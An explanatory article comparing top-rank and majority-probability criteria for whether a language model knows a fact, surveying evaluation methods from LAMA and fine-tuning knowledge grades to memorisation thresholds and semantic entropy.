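# Does a language model know a fact when it ranks the answer first, or only when it gives it more than 50 percent?

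## What are the two criteria, and when do they disagree?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. To find out whether a model knows a fact, a researcher can look at its answer and often also at the answer's probability. A right answer may have only a modest probability because the total is spread over several candidates. If the right answer is more probable than any other but has a probability of only 42 percent, does the model know the fact?

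Under the top-rank criterion, a model knows an answer if it gives no other answer a higher probability. Under the majority criterion, it knows an answer only if it gives that answer a probability above 50 percent. The two criteria disagree when the top-ranked answer has a probability of 50 percent or less, much as a candidate can win a plurality of votes without a majority.

### From a text to a list of probabilities

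The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. In its simplified example, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that", so even the top-ranked word has a probability below one half. Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the list of probabilities for every possible next token is called the next-token distribution. The vocabulary contains somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). Every token gets a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to 1.

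Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain how the model computes these probabilities. It turns each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of processing blocks then revises the vectors so that each reflects how its token relates to the other tokens in the text. From the output of the last block, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. This score, called a logit, can be any positive or negative number. Finally, the softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The softmax preserves the ranking, because a higher logit always gives a higher probability. It also puts the scores on a common scale from 0 to 1, which is needed to ask whether an answer gets more than half.

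A language model learns facts during training, when developers adjust its internal numbers so that it better predicts each next token in a large body of text. Much of that text states facts, so the model can answer a factual question by predicting the next tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", as in a list of questions and answers. A good model will give "Charles" a high probability there, and after "Charles" it will give "Darwin" a high probability too.

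Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and a model gives the distribution below. The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.42 |
| Sydney | 0.31 |
| the | 0.08 |
| Melbourne | 0.07 |
| located | 0.05 |
| all other tokens, none of them an answer | 0.07 |

Canberra is the right answer. A fifth of the total probability goes to tokens that don't name a city, such as "the", which might begin "the city of Canberra".

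### From the probabilities to an answer

Aboulalaâ objects to the common description of language models as predictors of the best next word, because a model gives a probability for every possible next word, and choosing one of them is a separate problem with its own rule.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so with the numbers above it outputs "Canberra" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to a dart landing at random on a line divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as its token is probable. Canberra has the longest piece, but the dart still misses it 58 percent of the time. A hundred draws would produce, on average, about 42 Canberras, 31 Sydneys, 7 Melbournes and 20 other tokens. Under either method, the program appends the chosen token to the text and the model computes a new distribution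 for the next position.

So the same model can look perfectly reliable about Australia under greedy decoding but be wrong about a third of the time or more under sampling. According to Aboulalaâ, chat systems in 2026 normally sample, after removing the least likely tokens.

Sampling usually has another setting, the temperature. The program divides every logit by this number before it applies the softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the probabilities, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises Canberra's probability from 0.42 to about 0.61, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to below 0.30. Neither changes the order of the tokens.

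A user can raise Canberra above 50 percent by lowering the temperature, without changing anything the model learned in training, but no temperature can put Sydney ahead of Canberra. Anyone who applies the majority criterion therefore has to fix the temperature first. Keeling and Street suggest the value that developers used in training, typically 1, as the natural candidate for a non-arbitrary choice. The table uses this value.

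### How the criteria relate

An answer with a probability above 50 percent always ranks first, because the probabilities of all the other answers add up to less than 50 percent. Every answer that meets the majority criterion therefore also meets the top-rank criterion, and no question can have two majority answers.

Whether the top-ranked answer also has a majority depends on the number of options. If there are only two, their probabilities add up to 1, so the larger exceeds 1/2 unless they tie, and the two criteria agree. With three options, an answer can rank first without a majority. Keeling and Street imagine asking a model a hundred times who directed *Fight Club* and getting David Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times. Fincher is the right answer and ranks first, but he doesn't have a majority.

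The more options there are, the lower the probability of the top-ranked answer can be. With n options, the average probability is 1/n, so the highest must be at least 1/n, but it can be only slightly more if the other answers split the remainder equally. With ten options, an answer with a probability of 0.11 ranks first if the other nine have about 0.099 each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the minimum is 0.00002.

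Under the top-rank criterion, a model counts as having an answer to every question, even when its probability distribution is almost flat, whereas under the majority criterion it often counts as having none. This is because some answer always has or shares the highest probability, but that probability need not exceed 50 percent.

When an answer's probability is below one half, that probability alone does not determine its rank. Canberra ranks first with 0.42 because Sydney, Melbourne and the other answers split the remaining 0.58. If Sydney had 0.45, Canberra would rank second with the same 0.42. How the other answers split the remaining probability can therefore change whether an answer meets the top-rank criterion, but it does not affect the majority criterion.

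The two criteria can disagree even on yes-or-no questions. The next-token distribution covers the whole vocabulary, so a model might give "Yes" 0.45, "No" 0.40 and the remaining 0.15 to other ways of starting a reply. "Yes" would then rank first without a majority. The proof above treats each answer as a single entry in the list, so the probabilities of different wordings of one answer must be added together first. This step is needed because *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) shows that one wrong answer can rank above each valid answer even when the valid answers jointly hold more than half the probability.

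Research on voting gives some evidence of how much this matters in practice. In voting, a program samples many answers to one question and keeps the most common. As the number of samples grows, the winner settles on the top-ranked answer, but this can take many samples when the top two answers have similar probabilities. In a hundred draws from the Canberra distribution, Sydney still has roughly a one in ten chance of tying with Canberra or beating it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) compares the two criteria on a log of repeated attempts at a set of problems. The correct answer took more than half of the attempts on 20 percent of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45 percent. On the remaining 25 percent, the correct answer came first without a majority because the model's errors were spread over many different wrong answers.

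A researcher who required a majority would miss more than half of the problems that voting gets right. But this gap comes from a single log, which counts finished answers, while the Canberra example counts single tokens. I expect the gap to nearly disappear on true-or-false questions and to widen on questions with many plausible wrong answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* notes that drawing extra samples for a vote only entrenches the error when the most common answer is wrong.

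### Output, belief and knowledge

Ignoring ties, a one-token answer passes the top-rank criterion when greedy decoding would output it. It passes the majority criterion when sampling at temperature 1 would output it more often than all other tokens combined. Both criteria describe behaviour, and whether either behaviour amounts to believing or knowing something depends on three terms from philosophy.

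Outright belief is all-or-nothing. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes it as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Credence is a degree of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson (2020) writes that she believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but her credence is about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.9 in the second. She also describes a middle attitude, withholding, for someone who is effectively undecided. Knowledge requires more than belief, because what we know must be true, and on the traditional analysis we must also believe it and have good grounds for believing it.

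People who ask whether a model "knows" that Canberra is the capital often confuse three questions. One is what text the model will produce. We can answer that completely from the distribution and the decoding rule, without a theory of belief. The model always produces "Canberra" under greedy decoding and produces it 42 percent of the time under sampling.

What a model states can differ from what it believes, if it believes anything. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, depends on that possibility. To measure lying, it first tries to establish what a model believes by looking for answers that stay consistent across related questions. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often, which the paper presents as support for the view that beliefs in language models are worth studying.

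Not everyone accepts that models have credences, or degrees of belief. Keeling and Street concluded in 2024 that it is at least plausible that they do, but that the evidence was inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, have since proposed a test. They infer a single number from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and check whether it helps an observer predict how the model will respond to new prompts. They find this description useful for highly capable models. That is a fairly undemanding standard, and a philosopher who thinks of beliefs as real inner states could accept the result and remain unconvinced. Even if models do have credences, it would not follow that the 0.42 in the table is one. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model's probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief.

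Neither criterion requires the answer to be true, so anyone who uses one as a test of knowledge has to add that requirement. If the figures for Canberra and Sydney in the table were swapped, greedy decoding would output "Sydney" every time. The top-rank criterion would then credit the model with the answer "Sydney", even though the model would not know the capital of Australia. If Sydney's probability rose to 0.90, the majority criterion would credit the same wrong answer. Aboulalaâ explains that a high probability marks a continuation as typical of the language, which does not guarantee that it is correct.

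Even with that requirement, the original table is a hard case. Canberra is correct and ranks first, so greedy decoding always produces it. But a person whose credence in Canberra was 0.42 might well say that she had only a guess, not a belief, and the traditional analysis of knowledge requires belief.

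## How do researchers decide that a model knows a fact?

To measure what a model knows, researchers take a list of facts, choose a way of getting answers from the model and set a pass mark. They rarely start from a theory of belief, and their pass marks vary widely. In one scheme, a fact gets the top grade only if the model's first choice is right under ten different prompts. In a study from January 2026, a model counts as having some knowledge of a fact if it answers correctly at least once in fifty attempts.

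### Ranking first

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed a test called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which many later researchers have followed. Each fact in LAMA has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For most relations, the researchers wrote a template that turned the fact into a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ____." By their definition, a model knows the fact if it correctly predicts the missing word.

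A prediction counts as correct here, and scores 1, if the model ranks the right answer first among the about 21,000 tokens in a fixed vocabulary. Otherwise it scores 0. The average score is the model's precision at one, which combines the top-rank criterion with a requirement that the top answer be true. Precision at ten is looser and gives a point if the right answer is anywhere in the top ten.

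The best model in the study was BERT-large, which fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. It ranked the right answer first for 32 percent of about 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata, in the top ten for around 60 percent, and in the top hundred for around 80 percent. So the share of facts that BERT-large "knew" nearly doubled if an answer in the top ten counted as knowing, rather than only an answer in first place.

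Petroni and colleagues also print 33 randomly picked examples with the log probabilities of the top five answers. BERT-large ranked the right answer first in nine of them. If these are natural logarithms, the usual choice, four of those nine answers had a probability below one half. For "iPod Touch is produced by", Apple ranked first with about 0.20, just ahead of Nokia with about 0.18. For the original language of the film *Mon oncle Benjamin*, French ranked first with about 0.82. LAMA gives the model one point for each. Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, but Canberra's 0.42 is clearly not an isolated case.

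Ranking an answer first is also an unreliable sign of knowledge. Petroni and colleagues used one template per relation and found that a different wording sometimes did better, so they call their scores a lower bound on what a model knows. Other evidence suggests that the scores can be too generous. According to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT's accuracy drops steeply when researchers add a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt, and BERT can guess some answers from superficial cues in the words. Questions with several right answers cause another problem. *KAMEL*, a 2022 dataset for similar tests, gives the example of Barack Obama, who speaks English and Indonesian. If the test expects "English", a model that ranks "Indonesian" first fails. Petroni and colleagues reduced this problem by removing the other valid answers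 listed in their data before ranking the rest.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used four grades for how well a model knows a fact, instead of deciding only whether it knows it. They were testing whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, makes a model invent more answers when the examples contain facts it didn't know, so they first had to sort facts into known and unknown.

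For each question they built ten prompts, each of which opened with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions and answers. They gave the prompts to PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt, at a temperature of 0.5. That makes ten greedy answers and 160 sampled ones for every question. The grades follow from the counts:

| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
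|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all right | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some right, some wrong | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | all wrong | at least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | all wrong | all wrong | 36% |

After fine-tuning on a natural mix of facts, the model was more accurate on questions with higher grades. It correctly answered 98 percent of HighlyKnown test questions, 68 percent of MaybeKnown, 14 percent of WeaklyKnown and 2 percent of Unknown. These figures come from a single model, because grading took 170 runs per question and more than 15 million in total.

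A fact can be HighlyKnown without the answer getting more than 50 percent of the probability, although the name suggests near-certainty. Canberra would qualify with a probability of 0.42, as long as it ranked first under all ten prompts. The grade measures how consistently the answer ranks first when the prompt changes. An answer with a narrow lead will probably lose first place under at least one of the ten prompts more often than an answer with a wide lead, so consistency and probability should go together to some extent, but the definition doesn't require them to.

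The scheme is very lenient at the lower end. An answer with a 1 percent chance in each sample has about an 80 percent chance of appearing at least once in 160 samples. Gekhman and colleagues count such facts as known because a model that sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. Most people mean more than that by knowledge, as the name WeaklyKnown partly reflects.

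The researchers compared their Unknown grade with a method in which the model estimates the probability that a given answer is true, and a fact counts as unknown if the estimate falls below a threshold. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 and didn't single out 0.5. When both methods labelled the same share of questions unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered more of the questions that the probability method labelled unknown, so the four-grade scheme was better at identifying facts the model lacked. The researchers call this comparison preliminary.

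Researchers still use this scheme. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies it but keeps only the HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. This makes the experiment cleaner but excludes the facts most likely to count as known under one definition of knowledge but not another.

### Beating one rival, or looking at them all

In knowledge editing, researchers change a model's weights to replace one stored fact with another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records for testing whether such edits work. Each record pairs a true answer with the false one meant to replace it. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and the Efficacy Score is the share of edits that succeed.

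The Efficacy Score compares only the new answer with the old one. Suppose an editor tries to make the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world, an example from *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), which still uses this score. If the edited model gives the Eiffel Tower 0.02, the Burj Khalifa 0.01 and some other building 0.60, the edit passes, although greedy decoding would never output "Eiffel Tower". Two other scores apply the same comparison to different prompts. The new answer should also be more probable than the old one when the prompt is paraphrased, and the old answer should still be more probable for neighbouring subjects that the editor meant to leave alone.

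This is a sensible way to check an edit, because the editor wants to reverse the order of two particular answers. It is a weak test of knowledge, since an answer can rank above one alternative and still rank below many others. Other researchers extend the idea by comparing many right answers with many wrong ones. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares such tests with definitions from epistemology and points out that editing researchers are inconsistent. They typically accept one correct prediction as proof that a model knew the old fact, but they hold the new fact to a higher standard by also testing it with paraphrases.

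Pouya Pezeshkpour, a researcher at Megagon Labs, argued in 2023 that ranking loses too much information. The right answer can have the same rank in a sharply peaked distribution and a nearly flat one, even though the two seem to reflect very different levels of knowledge. Pezeshkpour proposed measures that use the whole distribution. One relies on entropy, which captures how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy is the sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign reversed. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and no others are possible.

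The researcher measures the entropy of the model's prediction, gives the model the fact, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and measures the entropy again. If the fact makes no difference, the model presumably knew it already. A second measure, KL divergence, is calculated by comparing the distributions before and after, entry by entry, to find how far the probabilities have moved. The laboratory tested both measures by controlling how much BERT and another model, T5, knew about each fact, and both outperformed ranking by more than 20 percent.

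Entropy can rise even when the top answer's lead grows. The Canberra distribution has an entropy of about 2.1 bits, if all the unnamed tokens count as one entry. If Canberra keeps its 0.42 but the rest is split among 58 other words with 0.01 each, its lead over the runner-up grows from 11 percentage points to 41, but the entropy rises to about 4.4 bits. Canberra is then much more secure by the top-rank criterion, it still fails the majority criterion, and the model is more uncertain by entropy. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it stays the same if Canberra and Sydney swap probabilities. KL divergence does change, because the model then has to move more probability when it is given the true fact.

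### One right answer in fifty, or in a thousand

Some researchers test for traces of a fact that the model doesn't rank first. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, learns the codes of biomedical terms. For example, the code for ataxia is HP:0001251 in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs of disease. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the right code for 22 of 800 terms from this catalogue, or 2.8 percent, under greedy decoding.

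The researchers then drew 50 samples per term at a temperature of 1. If at least one was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of the code, meaning information that sampling can reveal but greedy decoding doesn't reliably produce. They classed this knowledge as high if at least 5 samples (10 percent) were right, and moderate if 1 to 4 were. They then fine-tuned the model on all 800 terms for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and noted when greedy decoding first produced each code.

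The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn a code if it had latent knowledge of that code and 11.4 epochs if it didn't. Within the latent group, the average was 1.0 epoch for codes with high latent knowledge and 3.4 for those with moderate latent knowledge. After adjusting for how often terms and codes appear in the literature, the researchers estimated that latent knowledge multiplied the rate of learning by about 2.6 (their table gives 2.72). By the end of training, the model had learned a larger share of the latent group than of the other group, but the paper gives the shares as 98.4 and 69.7 percent in one place and 100 and 60 percent in another.

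To test whether the grade predicted anything about facts outside the training data, the researchers also trained the model on 400 of 800 terms from the Gene Ontology and held back the rest. The model had 379 of the held-back terms wrong at the start, and it came to answer 22 of them correctly during training. Latent knowledge raised the rate of these gains by a factor of nearly 14, although with so few cases the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 43. Latent knowledge didn't predict whether the model would keep an answer it already had right, but with only 43 such answers, the researchers can't rule out a real effect. The model lost 24 of the 43 at some point, and having the term in the training data was the strongest protection.

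One hit in fifty is better evidence than it sounds, because someone picking codes at random from the ontology's 18,961 entries would have roughly a 0.3 percent chance of hitting the right one in fifty tries. Getting no hits is less informative, since a code with a true probability of 2 percent has a 36 percent chance of never appearing in fifty samples. The test detects reasonably well whether something is stored in the model, and the differences in learning speed support that reading. But they don't show that the model knew the code beforehand in any ordinary sense, just as a student who learns a phone number quickly because it looks vaguely familiar didn't know it before.

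Research on verbatim memorisation, which tests whether a model can reproduce passages of its training data, uses an even lower threshold. This research matters for copyright and privacy. In the older method, researchers give the model the start of a passage and check whether greedy decoding continues it word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, show that this test can miss text the model is able to reproduce. An early Llama model gave the exact continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 0.1431, but greedy decoding produced a slightly different text with a probability of 0.1477, so the passage failed the test. Under sampling, the model would still output the exact words about one time in seven.

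The newer method calculates the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models this way. They used continuations of 50 tokens and counted a passage as extractable if its continuation had a probability of at least 0.001.

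A threshold of 0.001 for a 50-token continuation is stricter per token than a 50 percent line, even though it is 500 times lower. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the whole continuation has a probability of only about 0.005. To reach 0.001, the token probabilities need a geometric mean of about 0.87. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the continuation would have less than one chance in a quadrillion. A long passage therefore almost never reaches 0.001 unless the model has memorised it.

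The low threshold also suits the risk these researchers want to measure. A probability of 0.5 means one copy for every two attempts, and 0.001 means one for every thousand. A publisher worried about copying cares how often the copy appears, whether or not some other text is more probable. A 50 percent threshold would exclude a passage that the model reproduces 49 times in a hundred.

The same researchers don't think the 0.001 threshold should settle legal questions. The 2025 paper notes that the practical risk may be small if it takes thousands of prompts to get one copy, although later work found that a single deterministic search can often recover nearly the same text. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect that copyright law will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. The threshold therefore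 depends on its purpose, even for the same passage, model and probability.

### Canberra and Sydney under every test

The table below applies the tests to the Canberra distribution from the previous section. It assumes that the probabilities are the same under every prompt and that only the first token counts. The last column shows the result each test would give for Sydney if the answer key mistakenly listed it as the capital.

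| Test | Pass mark | Canberra (0.42) | Sydney (0.31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, precision at one | first place | pass | fail |
| LAMA, precision at ten | top ten | pass | pass |
| Four grades | see the grades above | HighlyKnown | WeaklyKnown |
| Editing test | more probable than one named rival | pass against Sydney | fail against Canberra, pass against Melbourne |
| Entropy before the model gets the fact | none | 2.1 bits | 2.1 bits |
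| Latent knowledge | 1 of 50 samples | pass, with about 21 | pass, with about 15 |
| High latent knowledge | 5 of 50 samples | pass | pass |
| Greedy extraction | exact greedy match | pass | fail |
| Probabilistic extraction | probability of 0.001 | pass | pass |
| Majority criterion | probability above 0.5 | fail | fail |

The answer "Canberra" meets every criterion that has a threshold except the majority criterion, which requires a probability above 50 percent. Most researchers would therefore say that the model knows the capital of Australia, and many would put the fact in their highest category.

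The Sydney column makes that less impressive. The model passes the latent-knowledge test for Sydney almost as easily as for Canberra. It would very probably pass for Melbourne too, since an answer with a probability of 0.07 has a 97 percent chance of appearing at least once in fifty samples. The model can't know that three cities are the capital. Nobody reports this result, because researchers look only for the true answer. A lenient test separates Canberra from Sydney mainly because Canberra is in the answer key, and the difference between the model's probabilities for the two cities matters very little.

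Chance hits are unlikely for medical codes, where wrong answers can scatter over thousands of possibilities, but they matter a lot for capitals. A program that picked at random from ten Australian cities, including Canberra, would name Canberra at least once in fifty tries 99.5 percent of the time, and so would count as having latent knowledge of the capital. To make a fair comparison, researchers would also count how often each wrong answer appears and check whether the right one appears clearly more often.

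Tests that require the correct answer to rank first do better here, since only one answer can be first. They separate Canberra from Sydney by the model's ranking, and the answer key determines whether the top answer counts as knowledge or an error.

### Does any test use a 50 percent line?

None of these tests requires the right answer to have more than half of the total probability. Their cut-offs are first place, all or none of ten greedy answers, one sample in fifty, five in fifty, and one in a thousand. The whole-distribution measures have no cut-off. The editing test comes closest to requiring a majority, because it compares only two answers, chosen by the researcher, and the more probable one always has more than half of their combined probability. Canberra, for example, has about 58 percent of the probability it shares with Sydney, but only 42 percent of the total.

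A 50 percent threshold would also be awkward to add, because whether an answer passed would depend on the temperature. If Gekhman and colleagues had required more than half of their 160 samples to be right, Canberra would have passed at their temperature of 0.5, with nearly 100 right samples, but failed at a temperature of 1, with about 67.

The absence of a 50 percent threshold is only weak evidence against the majority criterion. Petroni and colleagues wanted to compare models, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi wanted to predict learning, and Cooper and colleagues wanted to estimate the risk of copying. None of these aims required deciding whether a model believes its answer. Gekhman and colleagues come closest to a claim about knowledge itself, because they justify their top grade by saying that a model should answer consistently if it knows the answer. Consistency is a reasonable requirement, but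 someone who always gives the same answer may still be guessing every time. A minimum probability has a more obvious use when a model may decline to answer, because someone then has to decide when a guess is worse than no answer.

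## What is being ranked: tokens, wordings or answers?

The verdicts on Canberra in the previous section were based on the assumption that an answer is one token. But answers often take several tokens, and a model can word the same answer in different ways or give it more or less precisely. An evaluator therefore has to decide what to count before applying either criterion, and this decision can change which answer ranks first and whether it has a majority.

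### Tokens that don't answer the question

In the Canberra distribution, a fifth of the probability goes to tokens that don't name a city. A researcher who wants to compare only the cities can drop those tokens and divide the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.80. Canberra's probability rises from 0.42 to 0.525, which meets the majority criterion. Its rank doesn't change, because dividing every probability by the same number preserves their order.

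Some of the dropped tokens may be the start of an answer, though. The token "the", with 0.08, could lead to "the city of Canberra" or "the city of Sydney", so the researcher first has to see how the model continues from it. If it always leads to Canberra, Canberra has 0.50 out of 0.88, or 57 percent. If it always leads to Sydney, Canberra has only 0.42 out of 0.88, or 48 percent, and loses its majority. "Located", with 0.05, could also lead to a city, and if both tokens always led to Sydney, Sydney would have 0.44 and would overtake Canberra.

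Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) show in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that leftover probability can't change the winner if it is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, because the runner-up would still trail even if all of it belonged to that answer. In their example, a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20, so "whirlpool bath" wins wherever the rest belongs. In the Canberra example, the leftover of 0.20 is larger than the gap of 0.11, so this rule doesn't guarantee that Canberra stays first. The rule covers only the ranking, and an answer with 0.48 and a safe lead could still end up above or below 50 percent.

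The prompt strongly affects how much probability falls outside the answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave six older models, including versions of GPT-3, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. When they showed the models the answer options without the question, the combined probability of the options rose from about zero to 67 percent on average, while accuracy rose by only about 6 points. Adding the question raised the combined probability by about 3 points and accuracy by about 12. The combined probability therefore mostly reflects whether the model has picked up the expected format, while each option's share of it reflects more of what the model knows about the subject. A 50 percent threshold on the raw probabilities mixes the two, so a model could fail because it tends to start its replies with "The".

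### Several wordings of one answer

Suppose a user asks which city the Empire State Building is in, and the model gives these invented probabilities to complete replies:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.30 |
| NYC | 0.25 |
| New York | 0.22 |
| New York City | 0.08 |
| all other replies | 0.15 |

"Chicago" is more probable than any single wording of the right answer, but the three right wordings have a total probability of 0.55. If the researcher ranks wordings separately, the model's top answer is wrong and no wording has a majority. If the researcher adds up the probabilities of each answer's wordings to get the answer distribution, New York ranks first and has a majority. The model can therefore fail both criteria or pass both with the same output probabilities, depending on whether the researcher ranks wordings or answers.

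Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They found that GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if "USA" is written as "U.S. of A." That wording is rare, so it has a low probability whatever the model has learned about populations.

Their remedy is to measure how much the question raises each option's probability, by dividing its probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". If "NYC" has 0.25 after the question about the Empire State Building and 0.01 after the neutral phrase, its score is 25. If "Chicago" has 0.30 and 0.03, its score is 10, so "NYC" ranks first. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2 to 58.0 percent, but lowered it on another set,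 ARC-Easy, from 73.5 to 63.3 percent. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that the method generally made the strongest models in their study less accurate.

Even where the method works, it can only help with the top-rank criterion. Its scores are ratios, not shares of a total, so a score of 25 ranks above a score of 10, but neither can be compared with 50 percent. Applying the majority criterion requires adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer, and researchers rarely have a complete list of them.

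### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Researchers can estimate the sum from samples. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) describes a method that samples several answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A smaller language model judges this, reading each answer together with the question because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement and can't entail anything. The method then adds up the probabilities within each group.

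In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1 as the capital of France. Grouping the first two gives Paris 0.9. They then compute the entropy of the groups, which they call semantic entropy. With natural logarithms, entropy falls from 0.94 before grouping to 0.33 after, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about how to phrase the answer.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether semantic entropy can predict errors, using ten sampled answers per question. The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless method scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and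 ordinary entropy 0.691. This is good evidence that grouping answers by meaning removes variation that has little to do with whether they are right. As the researchers point out, semantic entropy can't detect the error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Ten samples are enough for a rough warning of this kind, but not to tell whether an answer's probability is above 50 percent. An answer with a true probability of 0.55 appears in five or fewer of ten samples about half the time.

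The grouping can also go wrong. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), splitting one answer into several groups makes a model look less confident than it is, and merging different answers makes it look more confident. In the Empire State Building example, if the judge fails to match "NYC" with the other two wordings, New York loses its majority and drops to 0.30, tied with Chicago.

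Estimates of how often judges make such mistakes vary. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that their judge was right 92.7 percent of the time on one dataset and 95.5 percent on another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites an accuracy of about 94 percent for a large language model judging answers to short factual questions. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic groupings of answers with a human's and reports lower agreement, roughly 80 to 90 percent on pairs of answers.

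Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that the judge is the weakest part of these methods. They tested entailment models on pairs of correct answers that meant the same thing but differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The models gave these pairs an average similarity score of only 0.29. Sentence encoders, which turn text into vectors so that a program can compare meanings, made the opposite mistake. They gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact and so contradicted each other.

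The researchers then trained an encoder specifically for this task. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, had another model mark them right or wrong, and trained the encoder to place right answers to the same question close together and wrong ones further away. Using it in existing uncertainty methods improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons, and the best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest older method. Other researchers are still redesigning this step. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), for instance, replaces entailment with a standard encoder that reads the question and the answer together.

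Even with a better judge, people still have to choose what counts as the same answer. Hoche and colleagues assume that all correct answers to a question are equivalent, so their encoder learns whatever level of detail the answer key accepts. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to leaving the choice to the model. Several adapted versions of the model read each pair of answers and give a probability that they are the same. Two answers share a group if the lower estimate is at least one half, and a second, coarser grouping uses the upper estimate. But people still wrote the question put to those versions and chose the threshold of one half.

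### Answers that take several tokens

Suppose a user asks who designed a town hall, and the model gives "John" 0.55 and "Peter" 0.30 as the first token of the reply. It then continues as follows, again with invented numbers:

| First token | Second token | Whole name |
|---|---|---|
| John (0.55) | Hale (0.40) | 0.22 |
| John (0.55) | Marsh (0.35) | 0.19 |
| John (0.55) | Reed (0.25) | 0.14 |
| Peter (0.30) | Lang (1.00) | 0.30 |

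Other names share the remaining 0.15, each with only a small part. Greedy decoding picks "John" and then "Hale", but the full name has a probability of only 0.22. The most probable name is "Peter Lang", with 0.30. As Aboulalaâ explains, taking the most probable token at each step doesn't maximise the probability of the whole text. In a test based on greedy output, the model's answer is therefore "John Hale", while under the top-rank criterion applied to whole names it is "Peter Lang".

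Beam search can find the better name. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each by one token and again keeps the most probable. If it keeps two texts, it has both "John" and "Peter" after the first step and finds "Peter Lang" at the second.

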